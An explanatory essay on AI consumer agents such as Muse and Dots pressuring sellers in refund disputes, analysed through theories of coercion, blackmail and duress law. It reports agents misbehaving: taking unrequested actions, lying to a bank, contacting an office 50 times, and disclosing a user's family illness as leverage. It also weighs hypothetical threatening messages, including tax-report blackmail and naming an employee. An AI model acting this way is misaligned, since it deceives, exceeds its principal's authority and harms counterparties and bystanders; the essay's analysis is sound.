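# Threats, leverage and coercion by AI agents in bargaining and disputes

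## What an AI agent does in a dispute, and the terms needed to judge it

A consumer agent is an AI system that acts for a customer in dealings with a seller or service provider. The customer gives it a goal, such as getting a refund for a faulty product, and the agent finds the receipt, writes to the shop, waits on hold and fills in the form itself. These agents reached the general public in large numbers in the autumn of 2026.

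Pursuing a refund often means applying pressure. A customer who is refused can drop the matter or mention something the seller would rather avoid, such as a bad review, a reversed card payment, a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit. Customers have long done this, and much consumer protection depends on their being able to. An AI agent can do the same on a customer's behalf, at almost no cost per message, and the customer may never read what it sent.

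### What the products of late 2026 can do

Two of the best-known consumer agents are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and it topped the app download charts in its early days. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which its *Introducing dots* described as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. At first, only the more expensive plans and business accounts included Dots. OpenAI added them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2.

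To dispute a purchase, an agent first needs the record of it. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse and Dots can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar events. That is enough for most online orders, because the inbox holds the order confirmation, the delivery notice and the seller's replies, and a login to the shop's site gives access to the rest.

The agent next makes a request to the seller, and the examples that companies advertise are mild. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the policy covers the purchase, the store has already promised the money and the agent only has to claim it. ClawBeat's *10 ways to use Metas Muse AI app* (2026), a summary of a Mashable article,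 describes a case closer to a real dispute, in which Muse secured a $250 flight credit after a seven-hour delay.

Since November, Muse has also been able to make phone calls for anyone in the US who pays at least $20 a month. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, lists restaurants, insurers and cable companies among the businesses it can call, and customer service inquiries among its tasks. Google's Call for Me does much the same on Pixel phones. It uses the owner's number and shows a live transcript, so the owner can follow the conversation and take over. Grok Bot and the startup Instinct also call businesses, and Anthropic's Claude can do so through third-party connectors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, describes internal Meta posts showing that human contractors placed some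 of the calls made through Muse.

AI agents can already file forms and post in public. In *OpenAI Just Bet Big on Personal AI Agents. Is Customer Service Ready?*, Fisher (2026) pointed out in February that a personal agent can scrape a company's site, fill in its forms and email its support team at scale. An agent can also fill in the forms on review sites, regulators' complaint pages and many small-claims portals. In an October experiment, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked six assistants to recover a £350 train refund after the 28-day deadline for claiming it had passed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, reports that Grok 4.7 contacted a parliamentary office 50 times and that Gemini lied to a bank.

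There is the least evidence for agents disputing card payments. Dots can spend money through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for US subscribers to its Pro plan and which gives the dot a payment token in place of the card number. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user still reviews the items and the total, picks the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI aims to give agents more control later. Getting money back through the bank is a separate process, usually a form behind the bank's login. An agent with that login could probably complete the form, but reports of Muse or a dot doing so are hard to find, and the bank may well require its own fingerprint scan.

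None of this works reliably yet. Meta employees told the company that Muse had taken actions they never requested and had given them made-up information, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Accessed Private Apps* (2026). AI also handles complaints poorly when it only drafts them and a person sends them. In Couch-Friedman (2026), *Using AI to write complaints to travel companies won't work*, an ombudsman columnist who takes up travelers' cases warns that complaints drafted with AI go wrong. Some retailers, Steele adds, ban AI agents from their platforms. But CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* found consumers who say the technology simplifies their lives and helps them save money. An agent that gets most errands right is worth having for someone with many small errands, but an invented fact does more damage in a demand for money than in a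 dinner reservation.

### The chipped coffee grinder

In an ordinary dispute, a user buys a $180 coffee grinder from a small online shop, and it arrives with a chip in the housing but still grinds coffee. The owner runs the shop alone, apart from a student paid by the hour to pack the boxes. When the user sends a photograph of the chip, the owner apologizes and offers a 20% refund, which is $36. The user tells an agent to get the whole $180 back and goes to work.

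The agent could send any of six messages:

1. **The request.** "The grinder arrived chipped. Please refund the full $180, and we will send it back."
2. **The dispute notice.** "If we can't settle this by Friday, we will ask the card issuer to reverse the payment, and we will send it your listing and the photograph of the chip."
3. **The review message.** "Refund the full $180 by Friday or we will post a one-star review."
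4. **The court message.** "Refund the full $180 by Friday or we will file a claim in small-claims court."
5. **The tax message.** "You don't seem to be collecting sales tax on your orders. Refund the full $180 by Friday or we will report it."
6. **The naming message.** "Refund the full $180 by Friday or we will post the name of the employee who packed this."

In this example, the chip is real, the dispute notice describes it truthfully, and the agent has found a real irregularity in the shop's taxes. In all six messages, the agent asks the same person for the same sum. The messages differ in what the buyer would lose by following through, whom that would hurt, and how closely it relates to the damaged grinder. Most readers will already have a view about which messages an honest customer could send. Defending that view is harder because it requires defining what counts as making the owner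 worse off, and the baseline for that comparison.

### The terms

An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for, here the buyer. The *counterparty* is the person or firm on the other side of the dispute, here the owner of the shop. These roles depend on which side the agent acts for. A larger shop might answer its mail with a *firm-side agent*, an AI agent that deals with customers or suppliers for a business. The shop would then be that agent's principal, and the buyer would be the counterparty. The student who packs the boxes is neither principal nor counterparty, although one of the six messages is aimed at that student.

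The *underlying claim* is what the principal says they are owed. The buyer claims that the grinder arrived damaged, which the owner's apology more or less concedes, and that the right remedy is $180 rather than $36, which the owner disputes. So they are arguing about $144 and what happens to the grinder. The strength of the claim is separate from the decency of the pressure, since a buyer who dropped the grinder could lie in a polite request and one with a perfect claim could still send the tax message.

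Each side also has a *fallback*, meaning what it is left with if the talks fail. Negotiation textbooks call a party's best option in that case its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The buyer's fallback might be to keep a chipped grinder and take the $36, or to go to the bank or the court. The owner's fallback depends on which of those the buyer picks.

Some invented figures help to show how fallbacks shape a settlement. Say the chipped grinder is worth $110 to the buyer, and that the owner, after paying return postage, could resell it and clear $75. The possible endings then look like this:

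| Ending | Buyer has | Shop has |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the grinder and takes $36 | $110 + $36 = $146 | $180 − $36 = $144 |
| Buyer returns the grinder for $180 | $180 | $75 |
| Buyer keeps the grinder and takes $70 | $110 + $70 = $180 | $180 − $70 = $110 |

On these figures, compared with the owner's offer, the full refund gains the buyer $34 and costs the shop $69. A $70 refund with no return would leave the buyer exactly as well off as a full refund, and the shop $35 better off. An agent told to "get all of it" has no reason to look for that deal. The instruction is more at fault than the agent, but an agent that treats anything short of $180 as failure will use pressure sooner than it needs to.

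*Leverage* is the ability to make refusal worse for the counterparty, or agreement better. The buyer's ability to offer to pay the return postage is leverage of the second kind, though people tend to remember only the first. Leverage exists whether or not anyone mentions it. Every shop owner knows that customers can post reviews, and this is presumably part of why the owner is polite to the buyer.

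*Escalation* is a move from asking to a step that imposes or threatens a cost. A second polite email, sent after a week of silence, is still asking. But a step can impose a cost without threatening anything, and software makes this category large. Fifty messages to one office take up somebody's day even if every one is courteous. Which of these moves an agent should have to clear with its principal first is a separate question, and today the answer depends on the product and its settings. For example, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users of Dots choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time.

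A *credible threat* is one that the target has reason to believe will be carried out. The more credible a threat is, the more likely the target is to give in. Suppose the owner thinks a one-star review would cost $300 in lost sales, and giving in costs $69 more than holding firm at $36. An owner who cares only about money should give in if the chance that the buyer will post the review is above 69/300, or 23%, and otherwise hold firm. In general, a threat succeeds against such a target when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the threatener follows through, *h* is the threatened harm, and *c* is the extra cost of complying.

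The result of that calculation is the same whether the buyer is right, mistaken or lying about the chip, and it would not change if the $300 of harm came from a tax report. A threat with no merit can still be highly effective, so a seller's decision to pay is poor evidence that the seller owed the money.

### Two questions

The first question is when this kind of pressure is legitimate, and it is much older than AI. Philosophers have argued over what separates a threat from an offer, and courts have had to decide when to undo a bargain because one side used the wrong kind of pressure to get it. Their answers apply to the six messages whether a person or a program writes them.

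The second is what changes when software applies the pressure cheaply, tirelessly and at a distance from the person who benefits.

The effort needed to file a claim affects *p* in the sum above. A human buyer who threatens to sue over $144 has to find the form, pay the fee and give up a morning, so the owner can reasonably guess that it will never happen. If an agent drafts the claim in a minute, the owner loses most of that reassurance. The effort involved also affects how many people complain. Fisher cites a forecast by MiaRec, which sells software to call centers, that contacts with customer service could rise three to five times because asking for help takes no effort, not because more is going wrong. The forecast deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor, but the mechanism is plausible.

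An AI agent doesn't get frustrated and give up, which can help a customer but also burden a small business. Fisher observes that many companies built their customer support around people with limited patience, and obstacles such as buried contact details keep the number of complaints down. Where a company was withholding money it owed, the customer plainly gains from the agent's persistence. But the grinder shop has no support department, so the owner has to deal with the same persistence alone, reading email in the evening.

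The distance an agent puts between the user and the message is harder to measure. A buyer who types out the tax message has to look at it before sending it, and many would stop there, out of shame or second thoughts or because the owner had been nice about the chip. If an agent sends it, the buyer may see only a notification that $180 has arrived. Delegating can also harm the user. In the Vals AI experiment, one assistant disclosed a private family illness to five companies as leverage for the expired train refund, a detail that anyone reading the draft first could have removed.

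## How to tell a threat from an offer or a warning

Most philosophical work on coercion since the 1970s builds on an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick wanted to say exactly when one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some action A. In the simplified version that Scott Anderson gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
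2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Despite their wording, the conditions also cover pushing someone to act. In the grinder dispute, A is keeping the buyer's money. If the agent sends the review message, and the owner believes it and refunds the $180 partly to prevent the review, all six conditions hold.

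Ordinary commerce also comes close to meeting Nozick's conditions for coercion. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Anderson points out that a bookseller who raises a price is in a sense "threatening" to keep the book unless the customer pays more. The bookseller may well do everything Nozick requires of a coercer, so Nozick's account needs a way to tell threats from offers.

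### The two-conditional test

A robber tells a passerby that he will hurt her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. Whether this proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome she likes less compares with her situation in some reference case, which philosophers call the *baseline*. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline and an offer if it is no worse.

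As a comparison of values, let V(refuse) be what the proposer's response to a refusal is worth to the target. Let V(comply) be what the proposer's response to compliance is worth to her, ignoring whatever complying costs her, and let V(base) be the value of the baseline. V(comply) has to be higher than V(refuse), or she would have no reason to comply. Then:

- the proposal is a threat if V(refuse) < V(base);
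- the proposal is an offer if V(refuse) ≥ V(base).

Suppose the passerby would pay $10,000 to avoid the injury, so V(refuse) is −$10,000. People who keep their wallets normally go unhurt, so V(base) is 0, and the robber is making a threat. Now suppose a salesman will provide a vacation package, worth $2,000 to the customer, if she pays for it. V(refuse) is 0 because she gets no package if she refuses. V(base) is also 0 because strangers don't normally give away vacations, so the salesman is making an offer.

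A proposal's strength and wording don't determine whether it is a threat. The gap between V(comply) and V(refuse) measures its strength, and an offer of a $20,000 vacation might be stronger than a threat of a $10,000 injury. A robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life", but the company might be offering to save the customer's life.

For the review message, V(refuse) is −$300, the owner's guess at lost sales. If the baseline is a world without the review, V(base) is $0 and the buyer is making a threat. If the buyer was going to post the review anyway, V(base) is also −$300, and the same message is an offer to withhold the review.

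### Competing baselines

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each adjective can refer to what will probably happen or to what ought to happen, and the two can differ.

A *predictive* baseline is what would probably happen without the proposal. It is appealing because it requires only facts. We don't need a theory of property to see that the passerby was about to walk home unhurt. But it fails in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Since the slave expected a beating, refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, so the predictive baseline makes the proposal an offer, though almost everyone thinks it is a threat.

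Consumer agents could produce a mild version of this problem. If they routinely posted a one-star review after every imperfect purchase, sellers would learn to expect one, and a message demanding $180 to skip it would count as an offer rather than a threat simply because the bad practice had become common.

A *moral* baseline is what ought to happen. The owner ought not to beat the slave at all, so his proposal is a threat, which seems right. But in another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also perform some disagreeable task. If we suppose that the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, withholding them leaves the addict no worse off than he ought to be. The moral baseline therefore makes the new demand an offer, although it looked like a threat to Nozick.

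When the usual and the morally required courses of events diverge, Nozick used whichever one the target prefers as the baseline. The slave would prefer the morally required course and the addict the usual one, so both proposals count as threats. Michael Gorr asked why preference should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed using it in every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and against that baseline a utility that proposes to cut off people who don't pay is coercing them. Gorr limited which preferences count, but according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, he still accepted some odd results. For example, if Jones severely disapproves of Smith's watching television and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. A shop owner would presumably prefer a world without bad reviews, so a baseline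 based on preference alone would make nearly any mention of a bad review a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline for a different reason. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a worse offer. According to the ethics course handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), Frankfurt instead used what would have happened without the proposer's intervention as the baseline. Without the merchant, there would have been no goods for sale, so customers who refuse the new price are no worse off by that comparison.

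On Frankfurt's account, refusing to provide a benefit can still be a threat if the proposer has the target "in his power". This requires that the target can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return. Daniel Lyons devised the main counterexample, in which a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and asks for nothing improper, so Frankfurt's conditions aren't met, but he still seems to be threatening the college.

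It can also be unclear how much to remove when imagining what would have happened otherwise. The slave would still be beaten daily if the owner had made no proposal, but not if there were no owner. The review message is ambiguous in the same way, because a buyer who never mentioned a review might still have posted one.

### Rights, and an attempt to do without them

Alan Wertheimer gave the most influential moral account of coercion in his 1987 book *Coercion*. His account requires that the proposer threaten to make the target worse off than the target has a right to be, and that the target have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to do something wrong but trivial meets only the first requirement.

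The best argument for a rights baseline comes from a comparison of two pharmacists in Garnett (2018), *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*. A private pharmacist sells urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense it for free, demands a $50 kickback. Both patients must pay $50 or go without, but only the corrupt pharmacist's patient could justifiably demand the money back. The best explanation seems to be that this patient already had a right to the medicine.

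On a rights baseline, a shop that withholds money it owes can be making a threat too, even if its emails are friendly. If the grinder's buyer has a right to the full $180, an owner who says "take $36 or nothing" is proposing to leave the buyer worse off than the buyer ought to be.

Garnett also gives three cases that a rights baseline handles badly. A woman tells a partner who can't imagine life without her to abandon his religious community or lose her. A buyer offers a desperately poor man $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price. A government threatens drunk drivers with a fair penalty, and a driver who objects to the law obeys it. None of these proposals would violate anyone's rights, yet many people see coercion in at least one of them. Garnett answers that people use the word "coercion" in two ways. They use it to identify wrongs and excuses, where rights matter. They also use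 it to identify something bad in a person's life, having to act under somebody else's will, which can happen even when the other person is within their rights.

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tries to define coercion without appealing to rights. Zimmerman argues that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that an account that begins with a prior wrong can't explain this. He therefore keeps the expected course of events as the baseline and concedes that the slave owner is making an offer. But he calls the offer coercive because the owner actively prevents the slave from having a feasible alternative that the slave would strongly prefer.

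In one example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach, and then offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. In a second version, another factory owner finds the worker first and makes the same offer. Both owners exploit him, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper stranded him.

Zimmerman's account is useful for judging an agent that acts before it writes. Suppose a buyer's agent posts a one-star review on Monday and on Tuesday offers to delete it for $180. By Tuesday the owner expects the review to stay up, so the message is an offer under the predictive baseline. Zimmerman can still call it coercive, because the buyer's side removed the owner from the position the owner preferred. An agent could do the same with a lawsuit, and Zimmerman's comparison of two prosecutors applies to that case. One brings a serious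 charge because the evidence supports it, and later thinks of a plea bargain. The other has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor makes a coercive offer, which suggests that whether an agent's settlement offer is coercive depends partly on why it filed the claim.

A journal editor raised the hardest case for Zimmerman. In one version, a thief steals Q's car, which Q needs, and offers to return it if Q performs an unpleasant task. In the other, Q had stolen the car, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. The only important difference is moral, and most people would probably say that it matters. Zimmerman admitted he was unsure about the second version, but thought that a theory could be good even if it conflicted with a few intuitions.

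Zimmerman also requires high enough stakes: the target's utility from complying and escaping the consequence must exceed its utility from refusing and suffering it by at least some threshold *n*. On the previous section's figures, a full refund leaves the shop with $75, while refusing and getting the review leaves it with $144 − $300, or −$156, a difference of $231. Nobody can say whether that meets *n*. Zimmerman doubted that the threshold could be made so precise, and was equally unsure about a threat to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless its owner paid $199.

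### Anderson's alternative

These accounts all focus on what a proposal does to the target's options. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) focuses instead on the power of the person making it. On this account, a coercer creates or exploits a large power difference to constrain what someone else can do, whether or not that person wants to cooperate. Anderson's central examples are police officers, robbers and jailers, and physical restraint counts as coercion just as threats do. Identifying coercion this way requires no baseline and, in the central cases, no judgment about who is in the right.

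One advantage of this approach is that it excludes trivial pressure. Teachers threaten to penalize late homework and customers threaten to stop shopping at a store that raises its prices, but Anderson doubts that calling these threats coercion is informative. Similarly, a buyer who threatens a shop with a bad review usually isn't coercing it, because one bad review may cost the owner money but doesn't stop them from running the business. A campaign that drove away most of the shop's customers could count as coercion, since social disgrace can disable a person in Anderson's sense.

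A bank's dispute form is harder to classify. Anderson describes the power to exclude people from banking, credit and payment services as a relatively new kind of coercive power, and a shop that can't take cards has few ways to sell online. But banks and card networks hold that power, and a buyer can only ask a bank to reverse one payment, so a single $180 dispute falls well short of coercion. A company whose agents could direct disputes from thousands of customers at one shop would be closer to coercion, even if each dispute seemed minor to the customer.

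In Anderson's account, a bluffer relies on the reputation of people who carried out their threats, which Anderson compares to taking from a common stock without adding to it. If AI agents threaten lawsuits thousands of times and almost never sue, owners will eventually stop believing any buyer who mentions court, including those who mean it.

Anderson's approach ties coercion to broad power over others, so it is weakest in cases of small, unfair pressure. Philosophers often discuss a dry cleaner who won't return a customer's laundry unless she pays an unjust extra $10. Most of them call this coercion, and most customers would too, but a dry cleaner has no broad power over anyone. Anderson could reply that the cleaner is behaving badly in some other way, and that may be right, but disputes between shops and customers mostly involve this kind of bad behavior.

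### Mixed proposals, coercive offers and failed threats

Philosophers call a proposal that combines a reward with a penalty a *throffer*. "Refund the full $180 and we will post five stars; refuse and we will post one" is a throffer if the buyer would otherwise have posted nothing. Under the two-conditional test, it is a threat despite the promised five stars, because the outcome the owner likes less is worse than the baseline.

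Philosophers still disagree about whether a pure offer can coerce. Joel Feinberg thought it could, and imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's lifesaving treatment only if the mother has sex with him, though he did nothing to cause her situation. Frankfurt thought an offer could coerce someone by arousing a desire that they couldn't resist and didn't want to act on. This demanding standard also applies to threats, so an owner who calmly gives a $69 refund because the threatened review would cost $300 has not been coerced in Frankfurt's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement with Zimmerman may be partly verbal. In the kidnapping case, one could say that the kidnapping is coercive and that the job offer takes advantage of it.

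If the owner ignores the review message, Nozick's conditions imply that no coercion took place. Kiener writes in *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that most theorists agree "coerce" is a success verb, meaning that it applies only when the target gives in. Garnett compares coercion to deception, since a person who sees through a lie has not been deceived, and adds that standing up to a threat has a value that is lost by giving in. On Anderson's account, the sender may still have committed an act of coercion, because coercion depends on the sender's use of power.

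The two usages serve different purposes. A court deciding whether to undo a refund needs to know whether the threat worked. But whoever decides what an agent may send has to judge the message before knowing how the owner will react. If an agent sends the tax message to a thousand shops and collects from two hundred, it has still acted the same way toward all of them.

### Warnings

To give a *warning* is to tell someone what will follow from a choice without making that choice worse to influence them. Garnett's example is telling a traveler that a bridge is unsafe. The traveler changes route, but the speaker hasn't imposed anything. It would be different if the speaker had sabotaged the bridge to make the traveler turn back, or had lied about it.

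Anderson argues that a false warning, created by lying, is usually less serious than a coercive threat because the target can check the facts or ask for advice. A shop owner who reads that a card company closes shops over a single dispute can call and find out, but checking doesn't help much against a real threat.

In a consumer dispute, the buyer controls the consequence and so can't simply be reporting it. Whether the message is a threat or a warning therefore has to depend on the buyer's reason for acting. A buyer who has already decided to dispute the charge with the bank if the shop refuses a refund can honestly tell the owner so, because the dispute is the next way to get the money back and makes sense even if mentioning it has no effect. The same is true of a lawsuit the buyer really would bring. Reporting the shop's taxes gets the buyer nothing once the owner has refused, so the only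 apparent reason to mention it is to pressure the owner.

This test can't establish that an act is legitimate, because a robber who will take the wallet by force if he has to also has a reason to follow through. But the test helps with disputes, where the acts are mostly lawful.

Warnings and threats are harder to tell apart when an agent writes the message, because the person it represents may not have decided what to do if refused. The buyer asked the agent to get $180 back and went to work. The agent then wrote that a bad review was coming, because such sentences tend to produce refunds. This looks like a warning, but nobody had planned a review before the agent mentioned one. The agent could fix this by asking the buyer what they will actually do if the shop says no, and then telling the owner the answer.

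### The six messages compared

The verdicts below extend these philosophers' views to the grinder dispute, although none of the philosophers was writing about software that collects refunds. They are based on the same assumptions as before, that the chip and the tax irregularity are real and that the buyer is honest.

| Message | Predictive baseline | Subtraction baseline (Frankfurt) | Rights baseline (Wertheimer) | Enforcement approach (Anderson) |
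|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No threat | No threat | No threat | No coercion |
| Dispute notice | Threat, unless the buyer would go to the bank anyway | Threat | No threat | No coercion over one payment; possibly if card access is at stake |
| Review message | Threat, unless the buyer would post anyway | Threat | No threat if the review is honest | No coercion in most cases |
| Court message | Threat, unless the buyer would sue anyway | Threat | No threat | Draws on the state's coercive power, with its permission |
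| Tax message | Threat | Threat | No threat, since the report would be true | Draws on state power, but the owner created the weakness |
| Naming message | Threat | Threat | Threat, if the student has a right not to be exposed | Depends on the harm to the student and the owner's duty to prevent it |

The subtraction column assumes that the buyer's whole intervention is removed, and it gives the same answer for every message except the request. That answer is accurate enough, since each of those messages proposes a new burden, but it doesn't help a user choose which one to send. Zimmerman's account would give the same answers as the predictive column, but would add a category, coercive offers, for an agent that acts first and bargains afterward.

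Wertheimer and Anderson differ most over the court message. A shop has no right to be free of honest lawsuits, so on a rights baseline the buyer isn't threatening anyone. But courts can seize money from people who refuse to pay, which is the kind of power that interests Anderson. Anderson's approach doesn't imply that the buyer is doing wrong, because coercion can be justified and the state allows people to enforce their claims this way.

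The naming message is the only one in which the harm would fall on a third party, the student. Anderson would call the student the "hostage", the person the threatener would harm, and the owner the "oblique target", the person who receives the demand. Anderson thinks such a threat can coerce the oblique target if the target has a duty to protect the hostage, but not if the target merely feels bad for them. The owner, as the student's employer, probably owes the student some protection from public exposure over a chipped grinder.

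Most readers will find the tax message among the worst of the six, and neither Wertheimer nor Anderson explains why very well. A rights baseline doesn't count it as a threat, because the owner has no right to hide unpaid taxes. Anderson regards blackmail over a person's own wrongdoing as different from the central cases and arguably less interesting. Kiener describes a version of the moral view that explains the problem better. On this version, a proposal is also illegitimate if the act is fine in itself but has no proper connection to the demand, as when someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless they join a clinical trial. Blackmail and the legal doctrine of duress both depend on this connection.

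A rights baseline with that addition seems the most useful of these accounts for judging a single message. It permits the ordinary tools of consumer protection, and it gives reasons that a buyer could state openly to the shop. The predictive baseline is better for measuring how much pressure a message adds, and the review message shows why that is worth measuring separately.

### "Refund me and I will not post a review"

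This sentence is a threat if the seller's baseline is no review, and an offer if the baseline already includes one. As before, *h* is the harm from the review and *p* is the chance that the buyer follows through. If *q* is the chance that the buyer would have posted the review without mentioning it first, the message makes refusal worse for the seller by *h* × (*p* − *q*).

If a buyer rarely writes reviews (*q* = 5%) but the agent will certainly post one if the owner refuses (*p* = 100%), the message makes refusal $285 worse and is plainly a threat on a predictive baseline. If the buyer reviews everything, *p* and *q* are both 100%, so the message adds nothing to the cost of refusing and is an offer. The owner has equal reason to pay in both cases, since a refund prevents a $300 loss, and can't tell which kind of buyer is writing.

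A rights baseline doesn't require guessing *q*. The owner has no right to stop an honest customer from describing a chipped grinder, so posting the review wouldn't make the owner worse off than they ought to be. On this baseline, the buyer is offering to sell their silence, not threatening the owner. But the bargain leaves out the shop's future customers, who might have wanted to know about the chip.

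A buyer can mention a review without bargaining over it, for example by saying "We will post an honest review of how this turns out." The owner can still affect the review by changing the facts it describes. It might describe a chipped grinder and a prompt refund if the shop pays, or a chipped grinder and an argument if the shop refuses. Because the buyer will post a review either way, the statement is much closer to a warning, provided the buyer really intends to write the review and would write it fairly.

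## When threatening a lawful act is still wrong

Anyone may report a shop that fails to collect sales tax, and any buyer may ask a shop for $180. In many places, though, it is a crime to ask for the $180 in return for not reporting the shop. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail, because combining two lawful acts produces an unlawful one.

If people are free to do something, it seems they should also be free to say they will do it and to accept money for not doing it. The law sometimes allows this. For example, a homeowner who may plant a hedge that blocks a neighbor's view can usually accept money from the neighbor not to plant it.

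### Someone else's leverage

In 1984, the law professor James Lindgren gave one of the best-known explanations of why blackmail is wrong even when the threatened act is lawful. He argued that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. A person who threatens to report a crime uses the state's interest in catching criminals, and a person who threatens to reveal an affair uses the spouse's interest in knowing about it. In both cases, the blackmailer keeps the payment and the state or spouse gets nothing.

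This fits the grinder dispute well. The tax message frightens the owner because the state has a claim on the shop. If the owner pays, the buyer gets the $180 and the state still doesn't get its tax. With the court message, the buyer relies only on their own claim.

The economist Walter Block, who thinks blackmail should be legal, objected that the third party often has no right to the information. A man's neighbors, for example, have no claim to know that he wears a wig, so a blackmailer who threatens to tell them hasn't used anything of theirs. This is a serious problem for Lindgren's answer as a theory of all blackmail, but it matters less for the tax message, because a tax authority plainly has an interest in unpaid tax. Libertarians are still arguing about the puzzle, as in Dominiak and Wysocki's *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* (2026).

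Lamond (1996) offers a rival account in *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail*, arguing that coercive threats affect whether the victim's consent is valid. Threats are therefore wrong unless justified, though they often are. The puzzle of blackmail arises because the law rarely considers why people act. A neighbor may lawfully report a shop's taxes out of civic duty or spite, but a threat to report needs a justification, and the neighbor's motive can affect whether it has one.

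But this account also covers a lot of ordinary pressure. The court message is also a threat on some of the baselines described earlier, and it pushes the owner toward a payment they don't want to make. To say that the court message is justified and the tax message isn't, we need to know what counts as a justification. Lindgren's idea can help, because enforcing one's own claim is a better reason for a threat than using someone else's as leverage.

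A user who feels that a threat is fair may still be breaking the law by sending it. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* found substantial conflict between community views and much existing legislation. It divides theories of blackmail into those that place the wrong in how the target is treated and those that place it in harm to third parties.

### Undoing the agreement

*Duress* is the legal doctrine that lets a person undo an agreement made under illegitimate pressure. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), the threat must be improper, leave the target no reasonable alternative, and actually induce the agreement. A supplier who holds back goods to get a higher price hasn't put the buyer under duress if the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. The test for inducement is subjective, so an unusually timid shop owner can still claim duress.

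For "improper", American courts often look to section 176 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. The first part of the section, which appears in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), covers four kinds of threat:

1. a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or defamation), or a threat that would itself be one if it succeeded in obtaining property;
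2. a threat of criminal prosecution;
3. a threat of a civil lawsuit, if made in bad faith;
4. a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under a contract with the target.

A second part applies only when the resulting bargain is unfair. A threat is then improper if carrying it out would hurt the target without significantly benefiting the threatener, if earlier unfair dealing made the threat more effective, or if the threat is otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends.

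The second item has no exception for people who are owed money. Even a buyer with a perfect claim makes an improper threat by threatening prosecution, though they may threaten a lawsuit in good faith. Elhauge, a law professor, objects that "improper" and "bad faith" are labels that state a conclusion without explaining it. He proposes asking whether a threat is contrived, meaning the threatener would not have done the threatened act if they couldn't use it as a threat. This test is close to comparing *p* with *q* in the review example.

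English courts rarely undo an agreement because of a lawful threat. Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, earned almost all its income from selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. Several agencies said the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end its contract, both of which it was entitled to do. It then offered a new contract that required Times Travel to give up any claim to past commission. A Times Travel director asked to take a draft away for legal advice, but the airline refused. Times Travel signed and later sued to undo the contract.

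All five judges of the UK Supreme Court found for the airline. They agreed that a lawful threat can amount to duress, and nobody disputed that the pressure had caused the agreement or that Times Travel had no reasonable alternative. The remaining question was whether the pressure was illegitimate, and the judges disagreed about the test for that.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, found only two situations in which English courts had accepted lawful-act duress. In the first, someone uses their knowledge of a crime by the target or the target's close relative to get a personal benefit. In *Kaufman v Gerson* (1904), a husband had misappropriated money, and his wife promised to repay it so that the victim wouldn't prosecute him. The court refused to enforce her promise. In the second, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to leave the claimant little choice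 but to drop it. In one such case, shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal and promised the customer a replacement ship and full compensation. Once the customer had run out of time to look elsewhere, the shipowners refused to supply the ship unless the customer waived its claims.

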